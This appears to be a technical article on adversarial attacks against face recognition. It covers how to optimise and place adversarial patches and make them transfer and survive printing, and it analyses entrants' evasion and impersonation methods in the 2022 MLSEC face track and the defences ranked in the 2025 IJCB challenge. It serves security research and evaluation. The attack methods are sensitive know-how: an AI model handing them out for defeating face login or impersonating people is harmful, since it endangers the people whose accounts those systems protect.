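| | Surrogate 1 | Surrogate 2 | Surrogate 3 | Average | Surrogates fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match threshold | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.30 | | |
| Patch A | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 1 |
| Patch B | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 3 |

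The average favours patch A, which fools one network by a wide margin and misses the other two. Patch B is the better candidate for a transfer attack. An attacker can correct for this by counting only how far each surrogate still is from accepting the pair:

$$\min_p\ \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\big(0,\ \tau_k + m - s_k(x', t)\big)$$

Here $\tau_k$ is the threshold of surrogate $k$ and $m$ is a safety margin. With $m = 0.02$, patch A has a loss of 0.07 + 0.07 = 0.14 and patch B has a loss of zero. Once a surrogate accepts the pair by at least this margin, it no longer affects the search, and the remaining steps target the networks that still reject the pair.

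The choice of surrogates also matters. Tong and colleagues found that an attack's success often depends heavily on both the kind of alteration and the network architecture, and that ArcFace tends to resist attacks better than the other architectures they tested. They also found that knowing the architecture helps an attacker more than knowing the training data. These findings are a reason to build an ensemble from different architectures, since five models with the same architecture but different training data would probably add less.

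### Averaging over position, scale and lighting

A patch optimised for one exact position may not work as well in another. When someone wears the patch, it slips, the head turns, and the light changes. Even in a purely digital test, a patch that covers part of the face may slightly change the crop, because the software crops the face using estimated landmarks.

The standard remedy is to optimise the patch's average performance over random changes, a technique that researchers call expectation over transformation. At each step the attacker draws $n$ changes $T_1, \dots, T_n$, such as a shift of up to three pixels, a rotation of a few degrees, or a different brightness. With $A(x, p, T_j)$ the photograph that results from pasting patch $p$ after change $T_j$, the goal becomes

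$$\max_p\ \frac{1}{nK}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k\big(A(x, p, T_j),\ t\big)$$

The attacker computes a gradient for each pasted copy and traces it back to the patch. If $T_j$ moved the patch two pixels to the right, the gradient at each image pixel belongs to the patch pixel two places to its left. If $T_j$ darkened the patch to 80% of its brightness, the gradient is also multiplied by 0.8. The attacker then averages the traced gradients, takes one step, and draws new changes for the next step.

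Averaging gradients over nearby patch positions can reverse the direction of a step. Suppose the gradient of the similarity with respect to one patch value is 0.9 at the exact position, but −0.6 and −0.5 when the patch is shifted one pixel to either side. An attack that uses only the exact position raises the value. The three gradients average about −0.07, so an attack that uses the average lowers it.

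This resembles the translation-invariant method from the 2019 work on image classifiers, but that method can use a single blurred gradient only when the whole photograph moves. When a patch moves and the face stays still, the patch covers different skin and sits at a different distance from the eyes, so the attacker has to compute the gradient for each copy separately. With ten changes, five surrogates and 300 steps, one pair of faces takes 15,000 gradient calculations, or 150 times the average that the 2021 white-box contest allowed per image.

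The averaged patch usually has a lower similarity at the exact position than a patch made without averaging. Suppose the patch made without averaging reaches 0.55 there and 0.20 two pixels away, while the averaged patch reaches 0.40 and 0.34. At a threshold of 0.30, the averaged patch works in both places and the other works only at the exact position. At 0.50, only the patch made without averaging works, and only at the exact position. A contest that pastes every patch exactly where the entrant put it and uses a strict threshold would rank the less stable patch higher.

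Averaging over random changes may still help in such a contest by improving transfer. A pattern that depends on exact pixel positions is more likely to exploit a quirk of one surrogate model, and random changes disrupt such patterns, much as random resizing did in the image contests. To reward stability itself, organisers would have to move the patch, vary the lighting or process the image before scoring.

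### Choosing where the patch goes

*Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks* (Wei, Guo and colleagues, 2022) describes how earlier attacks placed their patches. Some put a patch on the forehead, nose or eye area, and others printed a pattern on a spectacle frame. In each case the attacker chose the position from prior knowledge and optimised only the pattern.

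A rough calculation shows why position matters. If the attack changes patch value $i$ by $\delta_i$ and the gradient there is $g_i$, the similarity rises by about

$$\Delta s \approx \sum_{i \in \text{patch}} g_i\,\delta_i$$

Suppose an attacker changes each of the 2,400 values in a patch by 100, in the direction that raises the similarity. If the gradients average one millionth in size, the similarity rises by 0.24. At a position where they average half that, it rises by 0.12. If the similarity starts at 0.10 and the threshold is 0.30, the attack succeeds at the first position, where the similarity reaches 0.34, but not at the second, where it reaches only 0.22. The approximation is crude for changes this large, so an attacker would use it to shortlist positions and then test them.

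Other attacks keep the pattern fixed and search only for where to put it. An attacker can take an ordinary sticker and use an evolutionary algorithm, which starts with random positions and angles, scores them, and makes new candidates from old ones. In a common version, a new candidate is $a + F(b - c)$, where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are three existing candidates and $F$ is a fixed factor. For example, if $a$, $b$ and $c$ have positions (30, 20), (50, 24) and (40, 28) and $F = 0.5$, the new position is (35, 18). The new candidate replaces an old one if it scores better. The search needs only similarity scores, so it also works on a model that the attacker cannot inspect.

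Wei and colleagues took the success of this approach as evidence that position is one of the main parameters of a patch attack, and set out to optimise pattern and position together. *Distributional Modeling for Location-Aware Adversarial Patches* (2023) searches for a distribution of positions instead of a single best one. This suits a worn patch, because someone placing it by hand can easily miss a good position that is surrounded by bad ones.

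Contest results therefore depend heavily on how freely entrants can move the patch. With a fixed mask, the ranking compares patterns, but if entrants can choose the position under an area limit, one with an ordinary pattern could win by placing it well. The shape and size of the region also matter. Tong and colleagues found that attacks printed on face masks are usually more potent than the other kinds they tried, even against adversarially trained models.

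### Patterns that carry over to a hidden model

A patch that can take any colours gives the attacker thousands of values to adjust, and optimising them can produce a patch that relies on details of the surrogate that the target does not share. Several attacks therefore restrict what the patch can look like.

*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition* (2021), part of which came out of an internship at RealAI, uses face-like features as patches. It compares them with patches from TAP-TIDIM, a method that combines translation invariance, input diversity and momentum. The surrogate and target networks both learned to tell faces apart, so both should respond to a pattern that resembles parts of a face. There is less reason to expect that arbitrary noise that changes one network's embedding will also change another's.

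A generative model, a network that produces images, offers a practical way to impose this restriction. Let $G$ be a generator that turns a code $z$ into a patch. The attacker optimises the code instead of the pixels:

$$\max_z\ s\big((1-M)\odot x + M \odot G(z),\ t\big)$$

Every step then yields a patch that the generator could have produced. The generator probably cannot produce the best patch against the surrogate, so a face-like patch can score lower there than an unconstrained one. It can still score higher on the target, in which case an entrant who tunes only on surrogates would pick the wrong patch. Entrants can guard against this by holding back a few networks to check for transfer, as the winner of the 2021 unrestricted contest did.

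*SAP-DIFF* (2025) uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. The method converts an initial patch into the model's internal representation, steers that representation towards the target person's features, and then adjusts the patch according to the target model's output. The last step makes it a query attack, but guidance from the diffusion model reduces the number of queries. In a contest that limits submissions, needing fewer queries could matter more than a small gain in transfer.

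The restriction can also be much simpler. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) starts with a blank patch and gradually adds Gaussian blobs, which are soft spots with faded edges. Each grey blob is defined by its position, width and brightness, so 50 blobs take 200 numbers, compared with 2,400 for a freely coloured patch of the size above. The attack uses only the output scores of an ArcFace model, and the patch evaded that model both in digital simulation and when people printed and wore it. This is evidence that the patch survives printing, but whether it fools models whose scores were not used to make it has to be tested separately.

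### From the screen to a printed patch

Printing and photographing a patch blurs it, and fine patterns lose the most detail. If a camera merges neighbouring pairs in a row of four pixels with the values 0, 255, 0, 255, both pairs become 127.5 and the pattern disappears. A smoother row of 0, 85, 170, 255 becomes 42.5 and 212.5, which keeps the change from dark to light. Attackers therefore often add a penalty for roughness, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels, which is 765 for the first row and 255 for the second. Soft blobs are already smooth without this penalty.

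*On adversarial patches* (2019) shows how much of an attack's effect can disappear on new photographs. It tested printed eyeglass and forehead patches against a well-known ArcFace model. For each set of photographs, it reports two average similarities, most plausibly one to the wearer and one to the person the wearer was impersonating.

| Patch | Photographs | Similarity to wearer | Similarity to target person | Difference |
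|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | Training | 0.041 | 0.648 | 0.607 |
| Eyeglasses | Validation | 0.317 | 0.451 | 0.134 |
| Eyeglasses | Test | 0.305 | 0.363 | 0.058 |
| Forehead | Training | −0.053 | 0.221 | 0.274 |
| Forehead | Validation | 0.273 | 0.421 | 0.148 |
| Forehead | Test | 0.323 | 0.391 | 0.068 |

The eyeglasses made the wearer almost unrecognizable to face recognition in the training photographs, but in the test photographs the patched face was only slightly closer to the target person than to the wearer. The forehead patch did worse than the eyeglasses on the training photographs and slightly better on the test photographs, so an attacker who chose by training results would have picked the wrong patch.

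Whether these patches succeed depends on the task. At Yang and colleagues' ArcFace threshold of 0.284, the average test similarities would match the patched face to both people, so the impersonation would succeed but the evasion would fail. For face identification, the target person only has to rank first, and the average difference of 0.058 is enough for that. But the eyeglass similarities vary by about 0.024 in each case, so the order could easily flip on some photographs.

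Physical attacks are even harder to compare. *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition* (2022) appeared nine months before the competition's technical report. It argues that most attacks are difficult to reproduce under complex physical conditions and that researchers therefore had no systematic evaluation of them. Wang, Zhou and colleagues wrote in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) that the field still lacked a systematic overview of such attacks.

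To make a physical contest fair, the organisers would have to print all the patches on the same printer and photograph them on the same people, in the same places on the face and under the same lights. With 20 teams, ten pairs of people, five head positions and three kinds of lighting, a single round would require 3,000 photographs. Pasting patches into stored photographs avoids this work and gives every entrant identical conditions. Organisers can also simulate shifts, blur and changes in brightness, though the test is then only as realistic as the changes they choose.

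## The face recognition track of the 2022 Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition

The Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition (MLSEC) came out of the computer security industry. CUJO AI, which sells security software to internet providers, ran the 2022 edition with Microsoft and two AI security companies, Adversa AI and Robust Intelligence. Entrants in earlier editions had to disguise malware and phishing pages. Zoltan Balazs of CUJO AI said the organizers added the face recognition track because the technology was spreading fast while many vendors seemed lax about security, according to SoS-VO's *Hackers Compete To Confound Facial Recognition*, a summary of an IEEE Spectrum article.

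The face track opened on 12 August 2022 at Def Con, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, and ran for six weeks. According to CUJO AI's *Call for Contestants to Compete in the Annual Machine Learning Security Evasion* (2022), the aim was to raise awareness of how attackers evade machine learning. Entrants had to publish their methods, in the hope that this would help the industry close security gaps, according to Biometric Update's *Def Con contest pits hackers against facial recognition systems*.

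### Ninety images and two scores

Adversa AI built the target system and set the task in a fictional scenario, in which an internet company wants its customers to log in with their faces instead of passwords. The company has hardened its model after internal tests and now asks outsiders to break it. Entrants could not inspect the system, but they could submit images online and see the results.

The ten people in the contest's 90 pairs were celebrities. For each submission, the service returned two numbers between 0 and 1: its confidence in the target identity and "stealthiness", the contest's name for structural similarity to the original photograph. An attack succeeded if the service's confidence was highest for the target and stealthiness was at least 0.5.

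The task was face identification, not verification, and the target identity only had to score higher than the others, with no minimum confidence. With ten identities, a confidence just above 0.1 can be the highest, although a real login system would presumably reject such a weak match.

The organisers added up the confidences from each entrant's best result for every pair, so the maximum score was 90. Adversa AI announced stealthiness as the tie-breaker, but CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2022* (2022), published after the contest, describes it as purely informational. This difference did not affect the leading places, because none of those entrants tied. The minimum stealthiness of 0.5 seems to have mattered more, and all the leading entrants averaged above it.

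### Attacking by trial and error

The simplest query attack on such a service makes one small change at a time and keeps it if confidence in the target has gone up and stealthiness is still at least 0.5. The attacker needs the confidence score to do this. If a change raises confidence in the target from 0.02 to 0.05, the model's top match is still the original person, so an attacker who sees only the name cannot tell that the change helped. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025), which tests several query attacks, notes that methods limited to the final label are generally less efficient. The contest returned a precise score for every image, which made query attacks easier.

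Niklas Bunzel and Lukas Graner of the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT came third by pasting the target's face into the source photograph. Their search adjusted the position, size, rotation and transparency of the pasted face. One way to write this is to let $\theta$ stand for all those settings, with $a$ the opacity (1 for a solid paste, 0 for an invisible one). Let $R_\theta(t)$ be the target's face after the attacker has moved, scaled and rotated it, and $M_\theta$ a mask with ones where that face lands. The altered image is

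$$x'_\theta = (1 - a M_\theta) \odot x + a M_\theta \odot R_\theta(t)$$

If a pixel has the value 100 in the original and 200 in the pasted face, an opacity of 0.6 makes it 160. With $c_t$ the confidence in the target and $q$ the stealthiness, the attacker wants

$$\max_\theta\ c_t(x'_\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad q(x'_\theta, x) \ge 0.5$$

Trial and error can work quickly because pasting a face involves only five numbers (two for position and one each for scale, rotation and opacity), compared with thousands for a freely coloured patch. Suppose a large, nearly opaque paste gets a confidence of 0.80 but a stealthiness of only 0.46. Shrinking the pasted face raises stealthiness to 0.57 but lowers confidence to 0.40. Rotating it to match the tilt of the head then raises confidence to 0.90 while hardly affecting stealthiness, and the attack succeeds on its third query.

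Bunzel and Graner also chose which part of the face to paste, cutting some masks by hand and generating others automatically. According to Adversa AI's review of the results, *MLSec 2022* (2022), they needed about 7.7 queries per pair for a successful attack and about 200 per pair for their final score. So they used roughly 96% of those 200 queries to raise confidence on images that already fooled the model.

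### What a query count measures

The organisers set no limit on queries and did not count them in the results. CUJO AI recorded 891,640 submissions to the face track, and the load made the service so unstable that staff had to keep restarting it. At 200 queries for each of 90 pairs, Bunzel and Graner would have needed about 18,000 submissions to reach their final score, or 2% of the total. Meinke, the winner, made more submissions than any other contestant.

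A raw count weights all queries equally, but on a real service some are much riskier for the attacker than others. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023) therefore suggests measuring a defence by how many flagged queries an attacker makes before the attack works. In the contest's login scenario, each failed query would be a failed attempt to log in as someone else. An attack that needs 7.7 queries on average to succeed fails nearly seven times first, so a rule that locks the account after five failures would probably stop it on many pairs.

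A transfer attack has a considerable advantage by this measure, because the attacker does most of the searching on their own computer. Zhe Zhao's team, which came second, used a local surrogate and made the second-fewest requests in the contest. Jérôme Rony, who came fourth, also used a surrogate and needed only a few hundred requests. If that figure covers all 90 pairs, he made only a handful per pair. Because entrants had no reason to limit their requests, the results are weak evidence of how well an attack would do under a strict limit.

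### The other leading entries

Much like Bunzel and Graner, Alexander Meinke began by pasting part of the target's photograph into the original and blending the two. The model rejected the result at first, so he had to optimise it. Once his images worked, he added Square Attack, a query attack, to raise the confidence further.

*Square Attack* describes a random search that needs no gradients. The attacker limits how far each pixel may change, picks a square at a random position, and changes the pixels inside it by about the maximum allowed. The attacker keeps the change if the new image scores better, discards it otherwise, and then tries another square. Defences that make gradients useless do not stop this attack. In published results, its advantage over other query attacks was greatest when any wrong answer counted as success, which is an easier goal than the one in this contest.

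Meinke had to tune the pixel limit. A large limit reduced stealthiness too much and a small one did not raise confidence, but a value in between worked. The tuning took hours and yielded an improvement of 0.0005%, which he joked was absolutely worth it. The improvement may have put him ahead of Zhao's team. If the figure is a share of the 90 available points, he gained 0.00045 points, which is more than his lead of 0.000418.

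Zhao's team started with adversarial noise, using the iterated gradient attack on an ensemble of surrogates with several additions to improve transfer. Rony also computed gradients on a surrogate. The hidden system crops the face before recognising it, and an entrant does not know exactly where the crop will fall. At each step of the attack, Rony therefore sampled many crops of the image and averaged the confidence requirement over them, so that the image would work wherever the detector cropped it. This is the same idea as averaging over random positions of a patch.

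Rony's description also suggests that he treated confidence as a requirement to meet, not as the quantity to maximise. With $d$ a measure of visible change and $\kappa$ the confidence he wanted, his problem would be

$$\min_{x'}\ d(x', x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c_t(x') \ge \kappa$$

That would fit his earlier research. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2021) presents a white-box method for finding the smallest alteration that fools a model. Adversa AI says his entry drew on several of his papers but doesn't name them. He got the highest stealthiness score of any competitor. When he later tried to raise his total confidence, he found he would have to redesign the attack.

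Ryan Reeves, in sixth place, used face swapping, in which software redraws the face in a photograph as someone else's. His own algorithm failed, which Adversa AI attributes to the hardening of the model, so he switched to a published one, SimSwap. He collected headshots of celebrities from the web, kept those that gave the highest confidence, and blended the swapped faces with the originals. He also tried many image dimensions and found that changing the size alone could raise confidence from about 0.50 to 0.99 or more.

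### A score with almost no room at the top

Adversa AI published totals for five entrants. The average stealthiness below is each entrant's published total divided by 90.

| Place | Entrant | Total confidence | Shortfall from 90 | Average stealthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alexander Meinke | 89.999912 | 0.000088 | 0.603 |
| 2 | Zhe Zhao's team | 89.999494 | 0.000506 | 0.541 |
| 3 | Bunzel and Graner | 89.998329 | 0.001671 | 0.641 |
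| 4 | Jérôme Rony | 89.984533 | 0.015467 | 0.678 |
| 6 | Ryan Reeves | 89.029803 | 0.970197 | 0.587 |

Bunzel and Graner's total works out to an average confidence of 0.99998 per image. They finished 0.001583 points behind first place, less than 0.2% of the points available for a single image. The differences that determine the order of the top four are too small for any operator to consider when deciding whether to let someone log in.

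The way that classifiers usually compute probabilities explains much of the crowding. Let $g$ be the lead of the target's raw score over the combined score of all the other identities. The usual formula gives

$$c_t = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g}}$$

A lead of 4.6 gives a confidence of 0.99, a lead of 6.9 gives 0.999, and a lead of 9.2 gives 0.9999. The first increase of 2.3 in the lead earns 0.009 points, and the second earns only 0.0009. If the contest's model used this formula, the leading attacks may have differed noticeably in how far they pushed the raw scores, with almost no effect on their totals.

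The totals also limit how often each attack could have failed. No confidence can exceed 1, so no single image can fall short of 1 by more than the entrant's total shortfall. Rony's worst image therefore had a confidence of at least 0.984, and the minimum is higher for the top three. All four entrants made the model name the target on all 90 pairs. If the confidences for each image add up to 1, the target can miss first place only when its confidence is 0.5 or lower, so Reeves failed on at most one pair.

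If every image met the stealthiness minimum, each of the top four had an attack success rate of 100%. A ranking by success rate, with stealthiness to break ties, would have put Rony first and Zhao's team behind both Meinke and the team of Bunzel and Graner. Under the actual rules, stealthiness above 0.5 earned nothing, so entrants had good reason to trade it for confidence. Zhao's team had the average closest to the minimum, at 0.541. Since each image had to score at least 0.5, at least 53 of the team's 90 images must have scored below 0.6.

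An earlier face contest avoided this crowding by using a different score. *Perceptual Quality-preserving Black-Box Attack against Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (2019) describes a 2018 competition in Moscow whose target returned the full embedding of each submitted image, a vector of 512 numbers. The organisers ranked entrants by average embedding distance, and the winners reached 0.928. If that is Euclidean distance, it equals a cosine similarity of about 0.57, so even the best entry was far from a perfect match. A full embedding gives attackers much more information than a confidence value does, but the score could still distinguish between strong attacks.

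### Whether pasting exposes the model or the rule

If an entrant covers the source's face with the target's, the photograph shows the target, and a model that identifies the target is arguably correct. How well the contest tests the model's robustness therefore depends on how much of the target's face entrants could add while meeting the 0.5 minimum.

It let through a great deal. Software usually computes structural similarity in small windows and averages the results. Suppose the pasted face covers a share $A$ of the photograph, with an average score of $r$ inside that area and a perfect score of 1 everywhere else. The stealthiness is then

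$$q = 1 - A(1 - r)$$

If the face fills 40% of the picture, an entrant can paste over all of it with something that bears no resemblance to the original ($r = 0$) and still pass, with a stealthiness of 0.6.

Blending can go further. Suppose the attacker lays the target's photograph over the entire original at opacity $a$. Assume that both have the same brightness and contrast in each window but unrelated patterns. Leaving out the small constants that the full formula uses to avoid division by zero, the score becomes

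$$q = \frac{2(1-a)}{1 + (1-a)^2 + a^2}$$

At $a = 0.5$ the structural similarity is 0.67, and it does not fall to 0.5 until $a$ reaches about 0.62. The rule would therefore accept a double exposure in which the target's photograph has more weight than the original. Two aligned portraits usually have more in common than unrelated patterns do, which would raise the score further. In its call for contestants, CUJO AI had promised points only if the altered face looked identical to the original, a far stricter standard than a structural similarity of 0.5.

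Later work by the third-placed entrants also points towards the rule. In *A Concise Analysis of Pasting Attacks and their Impact on Image Classification*, Bunzel and Graner (2023) found that pasting took an average of 4.6 queries to fool a FaceNet model and 1.8 to fool a classifier of ordinary objects, compared with 7.7 for the contest's model. It is not a meaningful failure for a classifier to report a dog after someone has pasted one into the picture. The contest's model may have taken more queries to fool because it was hardened, but the stealthiness minimum or the choice of faces could also explain the difference.

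Other results are harder to attribute to the rule. Meinke's first paste failed, so pasting in part of the target's face was not always enough. Reeves's finding about image dimensions reveals a real weakness, because resizing a photograph does not change who is in it. It is also odd for a model to assign more than 99.9% confidence to one identity when the picture contains parts of two people, although a classifier that must divide its confidence among ten names cannot output "neither".

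Rony's entry is the best evidence that the model can be fooled. Adversa AI says he was the only participant who did not try to combine two images, so his images did not contain the target's face for the model to recognise. They still got an average confidence of 0.9998 and were closer to the originals than anyone else's. A contest meant to test the model should have ranked this entry first, but it finished behind two that relied on pasting. The organisers could have checked whether the model misidentified the pasted images by asking people whom each one showed, much as the 2021 unrestricted contest did.

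Meinke, the winner, seems to have noticed the problem too. CUJO AI reports Meinke's view that the contest could be improved, and agrees that a future edition could make more use of the stealthiness score.

### What the organisers claimed

Adversa AI drew much broader conclusions from the results, writing in its review that face recognition cannot resist adversarial examples and that AI algorithms are vulnerable by design. Before the contest, its co-founder Eugene Neelou had said that every face recognition model, service or device the company's testers had seen was vulnerable. According to Biometric Update, he also told IEEE Spectrum that some of the best vendors have little or no protection against altered inputs.

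These claims come from a security vendor that sells such tests, and the review ends by advising companies to hire experts and test their models. Neelou may well be right about the systems he has tested, but he offered no figures outsiders could check. The contest can't support the general claim either, because it covered only ten faces and one model, which Adversa AI had prepared itself. It also gave attackers unlimited queries and exact confidence scores.

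The review's comparison of methods has a similar problem. It says adversarial attacks had the best overall combination of stealthiness and efficiency and were hard for defenders to detect. Yet Bunzel and Graner used no adversarial noise and had higher stealthiness than both entrants ranked above them, and the published results include no test of detection. *How stealthy is stealthy?* tests whether images altered by Square Attack, the method Meinke added, and other query attacks survive compression, escape automatic detectors and look normal to people. The existing attacks it tested passed some of these checks only at the expense of others.

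## The 2025 biometrics conference challenge, which fixed the attacks and ranked the defenders

The 2025 Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition ranked defenders, whereas the face competitions of 2022 had ranked attackers. Its organisers made all the attacks, and entrants submitted models to withstand or detect them. A high attack success rate (ASR) therefore counted against an entrant.

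Youverse, a Portuguese authentication company, ran the challenge with the Institute of Systems and Robotics at the University of Coimbra, as part of the International Joint Conference on Biometrics (IJCB). It opened on 17 March with prizes of up to $3,500, according to Biometric Update's *IJCB's facial recognition adversarial attack challenge kicks off* (2025). IAPR's *Competitions* lists two tracks. Entrants in the detection track built models to classify each face image as clean or adversarial, while those in the resilience track built recognition models that had to keep working on altered faces.

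The organisers received ten requests for the data, and the published results cover five teams. One of them, Team-Roma, included Niklas Bunzel and Lukas Graner, who had come third in the 2022 MLSEC contest by pasting faces into photographs. Nine of the 16 people who wrote the results paper were entrants, so some of its explanations of why a model did well may come from the people who built it.

The contest tested every model on the same images, so the models are easy to compare. But it gave nobody a reason to look for stronger attacks, which might have succeeded against the models that resisted the fixed ones.

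### Thirteen attacks made in advance

The organisers computed their attacks on an ArcFace surrogate, which they kept out of the evaluation. For training, entrants received clean and attacked photographs from LFW and CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The attacked ones came from ten methods:

| Group | Attacks | How they work |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated gradient attacks | IFGSM, MIFGSM, DI2FGSM, TI-FGSM, PI-FGSM | Many small steps along the gradient. MIFGSM adds momentum, DI2FGSM input diversity and TI-FGSM translation invariance. |
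| Searches for a small alteration | C&W, L-BFGS, DeepFool | Look for the least change that makes the model err. |
| Other searches | JSMA, Evolutionary | JSMA changes the few pixels that matter most. The evolutionary attack breeds better images from earlier ones without gradients. |

The private test used four attacks. One, SI-FGSM, is another relative of the earlier transfer attacks and averages gradients over scaled copies of the image. Another, PI-FGSM, had already appeared in the training data, so only three were new to entrants, although Tremoço and colleagues at one point call all four unseen. They also describe PI-FGSM as noise in small localised patches, but in the original algorithm, from *Patch-wise Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Network* (2020), the noise can cover the whole image under an L-infinity limit. If the noise at one pixel exceeds the limit, the attacker moves the excess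 to neighbouring pixels.

The other two attacks need no surrogate. Grid occlusion lays crossed black lines over the face. The most significant bit (MSB) attack changes the leading bits of the pixel values. A computer stores each value from 0 to 255 as eight bits, and the first is worth 128, so flipping it turns 100 into 228 and 200 into 72. Both attacks leave obvious marks. Tremoço and colleagues give no perturbation budget for any of the four attacks, so these success rates are not directly comparable with those of other contests.

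The private test set consisted of good-quality photographs like those in visa applications. Tremoço and colleagues report that it had 11,000 clean pairs and 100,000 negative pairs, which show two different people. The organisers used these to make 44,000 evasion attacks with all four methods and 220,000 impersonation attacks with SI-FGSM and PI-FGSM. The evasion total matches four attacks on each of the 11,000 clean pairs, but two attacks on each of the 100,000 negative pairs would give only 200,000 impersonation attacks, and the paper has no explanation for the other 20,000.

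### Catching altered images

The organisers scored detectors on four measures. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacked images that a detector passes as clean. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of clean images that it wrongly flags. The F1 score combines precision $P$, the share of flagged images that really are attacks, with recall $R$, the share of attacks that the detector flags:

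$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The last measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that a detector gives a random attacked image a more suspicious score than a random clean one, so guessing gets 0.5. The organisers ranked the five entries on each of the four measures and added up the ranks, and the entry with the lowest total won.

| Entry | APCER | BPCER | F1 | AUC | Sum of ranks |
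|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioLab-0 | 0.19% | 3.47% | 0.967 | 0.9995 | 7 |
| BioLab-1 | 0.16% | 16.98% | 0.860 | 0.9992 | 12 |
| Team-Roma | 8.73% | 0.43% | 0.950 | 0.9888 | 12 |
| Polish Samurai | 0.49% | 15.21% | 0.871 | 0.9967 | 13 |
| SaeidUCC | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.4661 | 16 |

SaeidUCC's detector classified every image as clean. It detected no attacks but raised no false alarms, so it ranked first on BPCER under the rules. Removing it would not change the order of the other four.

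The winning team, BioLab, came from two Italian universities and built a small network to detect fine-grained noise. The team trained it on eleven categories, one for clean images and one for each training attack, instead of just clean and adversarial. The detector adds up the scores of the ten attack categories. Suppose it gives an image 0.40 for clean and 0.06 for each attack. Clean is the most likely single category, but the attacks add up to 0.60, so the detector flags the image. This may help with unfamiliar attacks, which could weakly resemble several known ones without strongly resembling any.

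BioLab's two entries share this design and have almost the same AUC, so they separate attacks from clean images about equally well. But one flags 3.47% of clean images and the other flags 16.98%. The team trained them for different lengths of time and set different thresholds, and the difference in thresholds probably accounts for most of the gap.

F1 also depends on how common attacks are in the test. The published figures imply about 1.9 clean images for every attacked one, far fewer than most real systems would see. If 100 out of 100,000 images were attacks and the error rates stayed the same, BioLab-0 would catch nearly all 100 and wrongly flag about 3,470 clean images. Team-Roma's detector would catch 91 and wrongly flag about 430. Team-Roma's F1 score would then be about five times higher, and an operator whose staff must see every flagged customer might well prefer its detector.

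Team-Roma fed its network each original photograph along with several processed versions, including greyscale and compressed ones. Its AUC was 0.989 overall but only 0.773 on grid occlusion. BioLab and Polish Samurai stayed above 0.93 on the same attack, so a detector could spot the grid without having trained on it.

The overall AUC can hide such a weakness because it is the average of the AUCs for each attack, weighted by the number of images. If grid images had made up a quarter of the attacks, Team-Roma's overall AUC could not have exceeded 0.943. It was 0.989, so grid images must have made up less than 5% of the attacks. This is consistent with the private test set, where 11,000 grid images would be about 4% of 264,000 attacks.

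Tremoço and colleagues attribute Team-Roma's high APCER to this weakness. If the APCER pools the images in the same way, that can be only part of the reason. Missing every grid image would account for at most 5 of the 8.73 percentage points, so the detector must have missed a fair number of other attacks too.

### Recognising people in altered images

The resilience track used a combined score. One part is the equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the match threshold where the false match rate equals the share of genuine pairs that the system rejects. The organisers measured it on attacked images and combined it with the ASR:

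$$\text{robustness score} = (1 - \text{EER}) \times (1 - \text{ASR})$$

Team-Roma won with an EER of 25.93% and an ASR of 30.84%:

$$(1 - 0.2593) \times (1 - 0.3084) = 0.7407 \times 0.6916 = 0.5123$$

Three teams took part in this track. The table gives ASR / EER in percent for the better of Gradient Ascent's two entries and for the other two teams. Gradient Ascent's other entry had very similar results and scored 0.4193.

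| Attack | Team-Roma | Gradient Ascent | SaeidUCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – / 4.11 | – / 12.90 | – / 39.24 |
| Evasion, grid occlusion | 71.09 / 24.17 | 73.15 / 30.09 | 53.83 / 42.82 |
| Evasion, MSB | 81.75 / 22.89 | 99.95 / 50.65 | 94.98 / 55.49 |
| Evasion, PI-FGSM | 40.63 / 11.68 | 27.57 / 16.65 | 41.15 / 39.74 |
| Evasion, SI-FGSM | 14.00 / 6.46 | 20.81 / 15.03 | 41.30 / 39.78 |
| Impersonation, PI-FGSM | 19.84 / 7.09 | 13.87 / 13.04 | 46.82 / 41.09 |
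| Impersonation, SI-FGSM | 6.10 / 4.48 | 10.86 / 12.45 | 47.08 / 41.15 |
| Overall | 30.84 / 25.93 | 35.44 / 34.35 | 52.50 / 49.62 |
| Robustness score | 0.5123 | 0.4239 | 0.2393 |

Team-Roma blurred each photograph and passed it to FaceNet, a recognition network. Gradient Ascent cleaned the image with a large restoration network, then used a different recogniser. SaeidUCC relied on adversarial training.

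Team-Roma led partly because its model was more accurate on unaltered faces, with an EER of 4.11%, about a third of Gradient Ascent's. The team had started from a network pretrained on CASIA-WebFace, a large collection of faces that was not part of the contest data. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's abstract, which says that all models were trained only on the supplied data.

### What a blur removes

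A Gaussian blur $G$ replaces each pixel value with a weighted average of the values around it, and nearer pixels count for more. Averaging treats the photograph $x$ and the attacker's alteration $\delta$ separately:

$$G * (x + \delta) = G * x + G * \delta$$

The defence works if $G * \delta$ is close to zero while the blurred face $G * x$ is still recognisable. Take a row of three pixels, with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ for the new middle value:

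| Pattern in a row of three | Values | Middle value after the blur |
|---|---|---|
| Shading on a face | 100, 110, 120 | 110 |
| Noise that alternates | +8, −8, +8 | 0 |
| Noise in a solid block | +8, +8, +8 | +8 |
| Black line across skin | 150, 0, 150 | 75 |
| Skin of value 100, first bit flipped | 228, 228, 228 | 228 |

The blur keeps the shading and removes alternating noise. It only smears a black line into a wider grey one, and it can't repair a flipped bit, because the wrong value is the same throughout the area.

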